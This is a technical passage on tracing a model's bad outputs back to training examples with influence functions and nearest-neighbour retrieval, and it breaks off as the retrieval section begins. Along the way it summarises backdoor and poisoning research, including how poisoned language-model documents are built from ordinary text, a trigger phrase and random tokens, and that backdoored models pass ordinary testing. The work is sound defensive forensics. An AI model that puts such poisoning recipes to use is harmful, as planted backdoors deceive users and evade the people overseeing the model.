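# Gradient-based influence scores and nearest-neighbour retrieval for tracing model behaviour to training data

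## The task: tracing a bad output to its training examples

Training data attribution scores a model's training examples by their contribution, or their relation, to one particular output. The query is that output together with the input that produced it. The training set may hold thousands or billions of examples, and an investigator wants a short list of the ones the behaviour probably came from. Gradient-based influence scores produce this list by estimating how much each example pushed the model towards the output. Nearest-neighbour retrieval (kNN retrieval, for "k nearest neighbours") finds the k examples whose representations in the model are most similar to the query's.

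Both approaches work on a model that has already been trained. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of tracing with schemes in which a developer hides a marker in the data before training and later looks for it in the outputs. A marker can identify a source outright, but only if the developer planned ahead, and tracing without one gives a ranking or a probability.

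A small number of planted examples can corrupt a language model, which makes tracing them more urgent than it used to seem. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour at every size, while 100 could not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model processes), too small a share for anyone to find by reading through the data.

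### The running case

Ten contributors each supply 1,000 labelled photographs. An operator pools all 10,000, trains an image classifier on them and puts it online. Some weeks later a user reports that the classifier labelled a photograph of a truck "bird". The photograph has a small white square in one corner. Nobody knows yet whether the mislabelling is an ordinary error or was planted.

In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied almost exactly this setup. They divided image, text and malware datasets among ten contributors, let an attacker control one to four of them, and started each investigation from a single misclassification.

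The loss measures how badly a model predicts an example. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example's label, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss in small steps. Each step moves the model's parameters slightly against the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to those parameters. An example's gradient therefore shows how training on that example would move the parameters. For the query, the investigator computes the loss on the pair the user reported, the truck photograph with the label "bird". That loss is low because the model is confident in its wrong answer, and the investigator wants to find the training examples that helped lower it.

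A representation is the vector of internal activations that the model computes for an input before producing its answer. When two photographs have nearby vectors, the model's later layers receive nearly the same input for both, even if the photographs look different to a person.

Suppose that contributor 7 did plant the mistake. Twenty of the 1,000 photographs showed trucks, cars and ships, each with a white square in the corner and the label "bird". These poisoned examples plant a backdoor, and the white square is its trigger: the model answers "bird" when the square is present and otherwise behaves normally. In a language model the trigger is usually a phrase. Souly and colleagues built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The resulting models wrote sensibly until the trigger appeared, then wrote gibberish.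 Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, but when the same team fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data.

Ordinary testing tends to miss behaviour planted through training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that, on prompts without the trigger, poisoned models of up to 4 billion parameters kept their full capability and showed no sign of the planted behaviour. An investigator may therefore have only a single user complaint to work from.

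A careful person could still catch contributor 7 by eye, since a truck labelled "bird" is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every label correct and makes small changes to the pixels, chosen so that training on them changes how the model classifies some other picture. Rose and colleagues tested two such attacks: Witches' Brew, which targets particular inputs picked in advance, and Sleeper Agent, which installs a trigger. Their gradient-based tool was less effective against both than against mislabelled poison.

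### Cause, resemblance and blame

"Where did this mistake come from?" can be a question about cause, about resemblance or about blame.

The causal version is a counterfactual: had this example been missing from the training set, what would the retrained model do? The leave-one-out effect puts a number on it. In the notation of Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, slightly simplified, the effect of an example z on a query q is

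$$I(z) = \ell(q;\theta_{-z}) - \ell(q;\theta)$$

where ℓ is the loss, θ stands for the parameters of the original model and θ₋z for those of a model retrained without z. A positive value means that the example supported the output. Say the classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.95 on the truck photograph, a loss of 0.05. Retraining without one of the 20 poisoned photographs might lower the probability to 0.94 and raise the loss by 0.01, because the other 19 still teach the same thing. Retraining without all 20 might bring the probability down to 0.02 and the loss up to 3.9.

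The "cause" of an output can be defined in several ways. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares several counterfactuals, computing each exactly to rule out approximation error. Removing an example and changing its weight gave different rankings. The effect of a single training step was nearly uncorrelated with the effect of re-optimising the whole model after an infinitesimal change. None of these rankings is wrong, but an investigator who wants to know the effect of removing an example should judge a method by how well it estimates that effect.

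Similarity methods measure the distance between representations of the query and the training examples, without retraining the model. The working assumption is that the training examples responsible for an output resemble the query. Deng and colleagues treat these methods as a borderline case of attribution because similarity is a correlation, which does not establish an effect on the model's behaviour.

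Assigning blame to a contributor means combining the scores of everything they supplied into a contributor score. It also raises questions that no score can settle, such as whether the contributor acted in good faith. Contributor 7 may have downloaded those 20 photographs without knowing that somebody else had tampered with the website.

A small change to the running case can make the removal test and resemblance point to different contributors, neither of them guilty. If the attacker controls contributor 3 as well as contributor 7, and puts copies of the same 20 photographs in both collections, retraining without either contributor alone changes almost nothing, because the other's copies preserve the backdoor. Contributor 5 has honestly supplied some delivery trucks with a white sticker in the corner, correctly labelled "truck". These may well lie closer to the query than the poisoned cars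 and ships do, so resemblance would point to contributor 5, though if anything the trucks taught the model the right answer. Contributor 2 supplied most of the real birds, without which the model might hardly have learned to answer "bird" at all. Retraining without contributor 2 could change the output a good deal, so the removal test would point to contributor 2.

Duplicated training data is a problem for exact retraining as well as for methods that approximate it. Rose and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, even retraining without one contributor's data fails to trace a bad output when two contributors hold the same poison.

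Experiments on language models also show that the training examples that most resemble an output can differ from those that caused it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, distinguishes training examples that state a fact from examples that change the model's prediction of it. The team measured an example's effect by taking one extra training step on it and checking how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Examples that state the fact changed it much less than the examples picked by the team's gradient-based method, even in the largest model they tried. The two sets overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer. Deng and colleagues describe a related result on a small language model from *TRAK* (2023), by Park and colleagues. Deleting the examples with the highest influence scores and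 retraining damaged the model's answers more than deleting the true sources of the facts.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *DATE-LM* that resemblance can mislead a search for the training examples behind a bad output. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless chat examples and tested how well various methods could find them. Then they added decoys, harmful requests followed by a proper refusal, which look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for ranking examples by similarity of representations fell from 0.989 to 0.585, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks ahead of every safe one. Gradient-based methods also did worse, so they too can be misled by style.

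### How to tell whether a method works

Most tests plant examples known to cause the bad output and check where a method ranks them. In the original running case, 20 of the 10,000 photographs are poisoned. Suppose a method returns its top 10 photographs and 8 of them are poisoned. Its precision at 10 is 8/10, or 0.8. Its recall at 10 is 8/20, or 0.4, because it missed the other 12 poisoned photographs. Picking at random would give an expected precision of 0.002. Jiao and colleagues use recall at 50 when they trace facts to their sources.

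AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off k. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two poisoned examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned example scores higher in 5 of the 6 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The chance level is 0.5. AUC overstates how useful a ranking is when poisoned examples are rare. If the list in the running case had 100 clean photographs at the top and all 20 poisoned ones directly after them, the AUC would be 0.99, but an investigator who checked the first 100 would find nothing. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is stricter, since its chance level is roughly the share of poisoned examples, here 0.002. The large drop caused by the decoys was measured in AUPRC.

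Average precision summarises a whole ranking by averaging the precision at each correct hit. Suppose contributors 3 and 7 are responsible for the bad outputs, and one query ranks them first and fourth out of ten. The precision is 1/1 at the first hit and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. If another query ranks them second and third, the precisions are 1/2 and 2/3, which average 0.58. The mean over both queries, called the mean average precision (mAP), is 0.67.

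Reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the highest-ranked correct answer. It is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The same two queries score 1 and 0.5, so their mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is 0.75. When only one training example is responsible for the bad output, the two measures are equal.

With only ten contributors, a random ranking scores surprisingly well on both measures. If one contributor is guilty, the expected reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or about 0.29, and it rises quickly with the number of guilty contributors.

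| Guilty contributors out of ten | Expected reciprocal rank by chance | Expected average precision by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

These baselines affect how published scores should be interpreted. For one attack with four contributors responsible, Rose and colleagues report an MRR of 0.63 and an mAP of 0.54 for a competing method that tries to remove each contributor's influence from the model in turn. Ranking the contributors at random would score about as well.

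A ranking also puts someone in first place even when the mistake was an ordinary error and nobody is guilty. An investigator therefore needs a score threshold before accusing anyone, and thresholds are usually judged by their true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 scores for innocent contributors, taken from models trained on clean data. A threshold that only one of these scores exceeds has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 30 out of 40 guilty contributors exceed it in later trials, the true positive rate is 75%, compared with 0.1% if scores were random.

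Rose and colleagues aim for a false-positive rate of 0.1% because a false accusation can bring legal consequences for an innocent contributor. At 5%, with nine innocent contributors whose scores vary independently, each query has a 37% chance of accusing at least one of them. But a stricter threshold also misses more guilty contributors. In tests with one guilty contributor using Witches' Brew, the gradient-based contributor score ranked the culprit first every time (an MRR of 1.0), yet the culprit passed the threshold only half the time.

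Correlation with retraining can be measured without a list of the training examples responsible for the output. The tester removes examples, retrains the model, and compares the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. Suppose the scores predict that removing four examples one at a time will raise the loss on the query by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and retraining gives increases of 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. The Pearson correlation, which compares the values, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their order, are both 0.8. The chance level is zero for both, and neither penalises the scores for predicting effects about ten times too large.

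Retraining once per example is impractical for a large dataset, so many researchers use the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from *TRAK*. The tester retrains on random subsets of the data, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, and takes the Spearman correlation between predictions and results. Tens to hundreds of retrained models are typically enough. This method assumes that the effects of examples are additive. Copied poison breaks that assumption, because removing only one of the two sets of 20 photographs has almost no effect, while removing both disables the backdoor. Deng and colleagues also note that random variation between training runs can exceed the effect of removing a single example. When it does, a low correlation may reflect noise in the retrained models as much as the quality of the scores.

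## How to compute a gradient-based influence score

To get exact leave-one-out effects for all 10,000 photographs in the running case, the operator would have to train the classifier another 10,000 times. An influence function estimates all of these effects from the existing model. Influence functions come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning. Most gradient-based methods approximate the same formula and differ mainly in what they leave out to reduce computation.

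### Deriving the formula

An example is either in the training set or out of it, and calculus cannot do much with an either-or. The derivation therefore starts by giving one example an adjustable weight. Write J(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples, and suppose that training finds the parameters θ that minimise it. Now add the loss of one example z a second time, with a small weight ε:

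$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model. Since z has a weight of 1/n in J, setting ε to −1/n cancels that weight and gives the model retrained without z.

At a minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

This holds for every ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε must be zero too. At ε = 0 that gives

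$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z;\theta)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Removing z changes ε by −1/n, so the parameters move by roughly (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z;θ). Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss:

$$I(z)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

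As with the leave-one-out effect, a positive score means the example supported the output. Some papers put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of adding an example. Many also drop the 1/n, which does not change the ranking.

In the running case, the example gradient on the right is the push that one photograph gives to the classifier's parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a movement. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training examples. The parameters hardly move in directions that would sharply raise those examples' losses, but move a long way in directions that would not. The query gradient then measures how much the movement matters for the truck photograph.

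Including the inverse Hessian can change the sign of an influence score as well as its size. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images by their influence on the model's prediction for one test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, but many of the 7s were actually harmful because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the model less confident about it.

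### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose we train a model with a single parameter, θ, on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. With the squared loss ½(x − θ)², training sets θ to their mean, 4.

The gradient for an example x is θ − x, so for the number 10 it is −6. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1. The estimated effect of removing 10 is therefore (1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2. The mean of the remaining four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5.

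The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian of the full training set, which still includes the removed example, 10. With only the other four examples, the parameter moves 5/4 times as far as estimated. With 10,000 examples, this error would be about 0.01%.

Computing influence scores requires a query, such as the number 8, whose gradient is 4 − 8 = −4. The score for each example is its gradient times the query's gradient, divided by 5.

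| Example | Gradient | Influence score | True change in the query's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2.4 | −2.72 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.6 | −1.88 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −6 | 4.8 | 7.13 |

All the non-zero scores are too small, the largest by the most, but the ranking is right. The number 10 moved the prediction towards 8, and the small numbers moved it away.

Removing 4 and 10 together leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2, so the parameter moves by −2. The summed gradient estimates still give −1.2, because 4 equals the original mean and its gradient is therefore zero. Summing exact leave-one-out effects also falls short, giving −1.5, because removing 10 alone changes the mean by −1.5 and removing 4 alone changes nothing. Removing 4 has an effect only once 10 is gone, when it lowers the mean from 2.5 to 2. Adding up the scores of a contributor's 1,000 photographs ignores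 interactions of this kind.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that removing one example changes the model little enough for a linear approximation to hold. It also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, so that it has only one minimum and H has an inverse. Logistic regression meets these conditions. When Koh and Liang removed the 500 most influential images from such a model's training data, one at a time, and retrained it after each removal, the actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions.

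Neural networks violate the first and last of these assumptions. Developers usually stop training before it converges, and many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. H can also have negative eigenvalues away from a minimum, and the formula then predicts that the parameters move in the wrong direction along the corresponding eigenvectors. The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues, and λ is a small positive damping term that makes the matrix invertible.

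The repaired formula estimates a slightly different quantity, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains. It estimates how the parameters would shift if training put a little more weight on z, with a penalty for changing either the parameters or the model's outputs on the training data. The estimate therefore describes only small changes to the trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did not test how well it matches real retraining, and they expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a network.

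In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) interpret the formula in terms of retraining. Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. A training set therefore determines a probability distribution over models, and attribution means predicting how that distribution changes when an example is left out.

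Their argument goes through unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every step of training. Let r be the predicted shift in the parameters from removing z. With learning rate η and batches of B examples, one training step updates it as follows:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

The last term appears only when z is in the batch, and H_t is the Hessian on the batch at step t. Each use of z adds to the shift r, while the curvature of the loss shrinks it at every step. Since z is in a batch with probability B/n, it adds (η/n)∇ℓ(z) per step on average. Near a minimum, the two effects balance when r = (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), which is the influence formula again.

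Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that r converges to this value on runs that end at a minimum, without assuming that the loss is convex or that the minimum is unique. The proof requires a learning rate that decays at a suitable pace, and an example whose gradient does not point along directions in which the training loss is completely flat. Along those directions, H has no inverse and the shift depends on the history of the run. An investigator can then approximate a collection of models trained without z by taking a collection of trained models and moving each one by its own influence estimate.

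A poster on the work by Mlodozeniec and Reid attributes the poor results of influence functions in leave-one-out tests to researchers retraining too few models to distinguish the effect of removing an example from random variation in training. Fixing the random seed does not solve this problem, because removing one example changes which batch the later examples fall into, and a small early difference can lead to quite different parameters.

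A developer who controls the whole training process can instead use the method in *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which fixes the starting parameters and data order and computes the exact derivative of that one run's outcome with respect to each example's weight. The paper's retraining tests keep the same data order, so they measure exactly what the scores predict. The method works only if training is smooth enough, which depends on the training recipe, and applying it to a finished model requires being able to replay the run.

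The distributional argument makes it less surprising that influence functions work at all on neural networks, but it does not establish how accurate they are for a particular network. The theorem describes the limit of long training, whereas developers often train language models for only a pass or two over the data. The investigator in the running case also has just one classifier to explain, and an example that makes the mistake more likely across many training runs may have mattered less in the run that produced this classifier.

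### The cost of the exact calculation

Forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for a model with p parameters and n training examples. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and would take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient. An investigator can compute that product once per query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. Koh and Liang approximated it with repeated small corrections, each using the Hessian of a single randomly chosen example. This often takes thousands of steps, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models analysed with influence functions before 2023 had 300 million parameters.

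Even if the inverse Hessian took no computation, scoring every training example would still require a gradient for each one, which takes about as much computation as one pass of training. For a large language model, this often costs more than a million dollars, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Most investigators could not afford to repeat it for each query.

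### EK-FAC: approximating the Hessian

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) exploits the structure of gradients in a linear layer. For each token, or each position in an image, backpropagation computes the layer's input vector a and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weight matrix W is a sum of outer products of these vectors:

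$$\nabla_W\,\ell=\sum_t g_t\,a_t^{\top}$$

K-FAC, a simpler method, ignores interactions between layers and treats a and g as statistically independent. It can then replace the layer's block of G with two small matrices: A, the average of aaᵀ, and S, the average of ggᵀ. Applying the inverse to a gradient matrix V takes two matrix multiplications, S⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block of G has 5.6 trillion entries, while A and S together have about 10 million.

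EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A and S but measures afresh how much the gradients vary along each combined direction. With those eigenvectors in Q and the measured variances on the diagonal of Λ, the approximation is

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v\approx Q\,(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^{\top}v$$

This means rotating the query gradient v into the new directions, dividing each coordinate by its curvature plus the damping term, and rotating the result back. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, finding the eigenvectors takes about M³ + P³ operations, but this only has to be done once per model. Each query then takes about M²P + MP² operations, similar to a step of backpropagation. The stored matrices for the GPT-2 layer take up about five times as much memory as its weights.

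Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion parameters. They treated the attention layers as fixed and scored only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of the parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. The accuracy of the estimates fell from 0.612 to 0.523, and the time per comparison fell from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds.

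Computing the training gradients remained the bottleneck. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this discards any example that influenced the model without sharing the query's wording. They also compressed hundreds of query gradients into low-rank matrices and held them in memory together, so they could compute each training gradient once and use it for every query. Even so, they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

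More accurate Hessian approximations seem to give better influence scores. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) compared approximations of increasing quality on a controlled classification task and found that the scores improved consistently. This improvement was not guaranteed, because the influence formula is itself an approximation whose assumptions fail for neural networks.

### TracIn and GAS: comparing gradients during training

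TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. When training takes a step on example z with learning rate η, the parameters move by −η∇ℓ(z). The query's loss then falls by about η∇ℓ(q)·∇ℓ(z), and adding up these reductions over every step that used z gives its score. In practice, developers save the parameters only now and then, so the common version of the method, TracInCP, adds up the products over saved checkpoints t:

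$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z)=\sum_t\frac{\eta_t}{b}\;\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)$$

where b is the batch size. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, point out an advantage of scoring every example at every checkpoint. If the score counts only the steps that used an example, two identical photographs can receive very different scores because they happened to fall into different batches.

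TracIn does not account for how later training changes the effect of a step. An early step on z may lower the query's loss, and thousands of later steps may then undo or amplify that change, but the sum includes only the initial reduction. The compute required also grows with the number of checkpoints, since each one needs its own gradient pass over the training data. With a single checkpoint, usually the final model, the method reduces to one dot product per example, known as Grad-Dot. This is the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of H.

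The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers commonly train language models with the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each coordinate of the update by a running estimate of its usual size, so the parameters do not move exactly against the gradient. Newer methods apply the same division before comparing examples. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes this correction in a software library that runs on existing training code.

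Their library also computes exact dot products without ever assembling a full gradient. For one linear layer and two examples, the product is

$$\nabla_W\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_W\ell(q)=\sum_{t}\sum_{s}\,(a^{z}_t\cdot a^{q}_s)\,(g^{z}_t\cdot g^{q}_s)$$

which needs only the short vectors a and g. The double sum compares every token of one example with every token of the other, so it becomes expensive for long texts. The library estimates the cost of both routes for each layer and takes the cheaper one. On four H200 graphics processors, Liu and colleagues ran Grad-Dot, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters.

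GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), from Hammoudeh and Lowd, replaces TracIn's dot product with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$I_{\text{GAS}}(z)=\sum_t\frac{\eta_t}{b}\;\frac{\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)\rVert}$$

Suppose that at one checkpoint the query's gradient is (1, 1), a poisoned photograph's is (0.1, 0.1) and a clean photograph's is (3, −1). The dot products are 0.2 and 2, so TracIn ranks the clean photograph first. The cosines are 1 and 0.45, so GAS ranks the poisoned one first. The difference matters because an example's gradient is small once the model has learned it well.

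Normalising the gradients adds almost no computation, but the score no longer estimates a change in loss. A photograph that moved the parameters slightly in exactly the right direction can outrank one that moved them a long way in roughly the right direction. Normalising the whole gradient can also let a few layers dominate the score. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the size of the query's gradient. A variant of GAS therefore normalises each layer separately.

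### TRAK and TrackStar: projecting and whitening gradients

The gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so nobody can store one for each of a million examples. Random projection shrinks it. Multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix P, with k rows and one column per parameter, produces vectors of only k numbers whose dot products are approximately those of the full gradients. The influence formula then becomes

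$$I(z)\approx(P\nabla\ell(q))^{\top}\,(PHP^{\top})^{-1}\,(P\nabla\ell(z))$$

which requires the inverse of only a k × k matrix. The investigator computes the projected training gradients once, saves them and reuses them for every later query.

*TRAK* made this approach popular. It replaces the projected Hessian with R, the sum over training examples of each projected gradient's outer product with itself. It also averages the scores from several separately trained models, which suits the distributional reading of influence. In the *dattri* benchmarks on smaller models (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), influence functions did well on linear models, but TRAK generally did best on neural networks.

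Multiplying by R⁻¹ in the middle of the formula is the same as first multiplying each gradient by R^(−1/2), which is called whitening. It reduces the weight of directions in which all the gradients are large. Suppose outdoor scenes give every photograph a gradient of around 10 in one direction, while the white square shows up in a second direction where gradients are usually around 1. The query's gradient is (10, 1), a clean photograph's is (10, −1) and a poisoned one's is (5, 1). The query's dot product is 99 with the clean photograph and 51 with the poisoned one, so the clean photograph ranks higher. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 turns the vectors into (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0.5, 1). The dot products are now 0 and 1.5, so the poisoned photograph ranks higher.

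Projection loses information, and the right value of k is hard to know in advance. In *TRAK*'s experiments, accuracy rose with k up to a point and then fell, and the best k was higher when the scores came from more models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows theoretically that too small a k can hide an influential example among unrelated ones. Reducing d dimensions to k multiplies the influential example's score by about k/d and the upper bound on unrelated examples' scores by about the square root of k/d. When k/d is 1/100, the influential example's score becomes about 100 times smaller, while the bound becomes only about 10 times smaller.

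TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines projection with most of the corrections above. It turns each example into a vector

$$\phi(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and scores it by the cosine between φ(z) and φ(q). V holds the optimiser's estimate of the average squared gradient for each parameter. Dividing by its square root before the projection tones down individual parameters with unusually large gradients, which whitening cannot single out once the projection has mixed them together.

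TrackStar also estimates R partly from the queries. Queries that share a template, such as "X is located in the following country", have large gradient components in common, and without this step the top results tend to be texts that merely match the template. However, this step makes the scores depend on which other queries the investigator includes.

The team set k, the length of each vector, to 65,536 and searched all 365 million examples (160 billion tokens) they had used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model. Storing a vector for every example at two bytes per number would take about 48 terabytes.

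### LoGRA and LoRIF: making the index smaller

The projection matrix can be a bigger problem than the gradients. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a k of about 4,000, Choe and colleagues calculate that it would occupy 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGRA, reduces this to about 1 gigabyte by projecting the two vectors that make up each gradient separately:

$$\tilde G(z)=\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\,g_t)\,(P_{\text{in}}\,a_t)^{\top}$$

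For the earlier GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, if P_in reduces the inputs to 96 numbers and P_out reduces the outputs to 384, the projected gradient has 36,864 entries instead of 2.4 million, and the computer never has to build the full gradient. LoGRA then computes the score with the projected influence formula, using a separate inverse for each layer. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a billion tokens of data, LoGRA processed up to 6,500 times as many comparisons per second as EK-FAC. Much of the gain comes from reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them.

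Reading the stored gradients then becomes the slow part. When Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed LoGRA on GPT-2 small in *LoRIF*, loading gradients from disk took 96% of the time. LoRIF stores each projected gradient as a product of two thin matrices, uvᵀ. In the most compressed version, each matrix is a single vector, so the GPT-2 layer needs 96 + 384 = 480 numbers per example instead of 36,864.

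LoRIF also simplifies the Hessian. It finds the r directions in which the training gradients are largest, with singular values σ₁ to σ_r, and corrects for curvature only along those. The score is

$$I(z)\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\,g_q\cdot g_z-\sum_{i=1}^{r}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-\frac{1}{\lambda+\sigma_i^2}\right)(v_i\cdot g_q)(v_i\cdot g_z)$$

where g_q and g_z are the projected gradients and v_i is the i-th direction. The first term is a plain dot product, and the sum takes away the excess weight of the dominant directions. For a layer with D numbers per projected gradient, memory falls from D² to Dr. That makes room for a larger D, and Li and colleagues found that spending storage on a larger projection improved accuracy more than storing a smaller one more precisely.

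Their tests compared several of these methods on GPT-2 small, using about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries, and measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score.

| Method | Accuracy (LDS) | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| Grad-Dot, projected | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
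| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |

EK-FAC was the most accurate, but it recomputed the training gradients, so it suits an investigator with a few important queries and a modest amount of data. Grad-Dot and LoGRA used projections of the same size, so most of the gap between Grad-Dot's 0.06 and LoGRA's 0.31 comes from Grad-Dot ignoring curvature. None of the methods was highly accurate. In a separate test that averaged over 50 random seeds, LoRIF's influence scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the true effects of removing single examples.

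Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The smaller of their two indexes was 334 GiB and answered 1,000 queries in under four minutes. Building the index still requires a gradient for every example, and they have not tried the method on a full pretraining corpus. For further savings, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies one-bit projections to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the software library *Bergson* (2026) can keep gradients on disk and search them with an approximate nearest-neighbour index.

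The recent variant that needs the least compute is SimpleLoRIF, which Reddy, Abbas and colleagues built in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) to find fine-tuning data that weakens a model's safety. It stores 64 numbers per layer and computes gradients for only the last four transformer blocks, so backpropagation covers only a small part of the network. On eight H100 GPUs, it processed 939,343 examples in about an hour. On a test task, using two blocks was noticeably less accurate than using four, and using six or eight was hardly better.

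SimpleLoRIF also drops the curvature correction. This can change the ranking of training examples, as the whitening example shows, although Reddy and colleagues justify it by reasoning that they need only the ranking and not the size of the scores. How much this matters seems to vary with the model and the measure. Li and colleagues ran the fact-tracing study's extra-training-step test on a 7-billion-parameter model. The probability of the query's output rose by 0.41% with Grad-Dot's top-ranked examples and by 0.55% with LoGRA's, a much narrower gap than on GPT-2 small.

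## How to retrieve nearest neighbours in representation space

SimpleLoRIF saves compute by leaving out the Hessian. kNN retrieval also leaves out the gradients, so it needs only the activations from running each training example through the model once.

### The procedure

In the running case, the investigator runs all 10,000 photographs through the classifier and saves the vector that reaches its last layer for each one, then does the same for the truck photograph from the complaint. If h_z is a training photograph's vector and h_q is the query's, the usual score is their cosine similarity:

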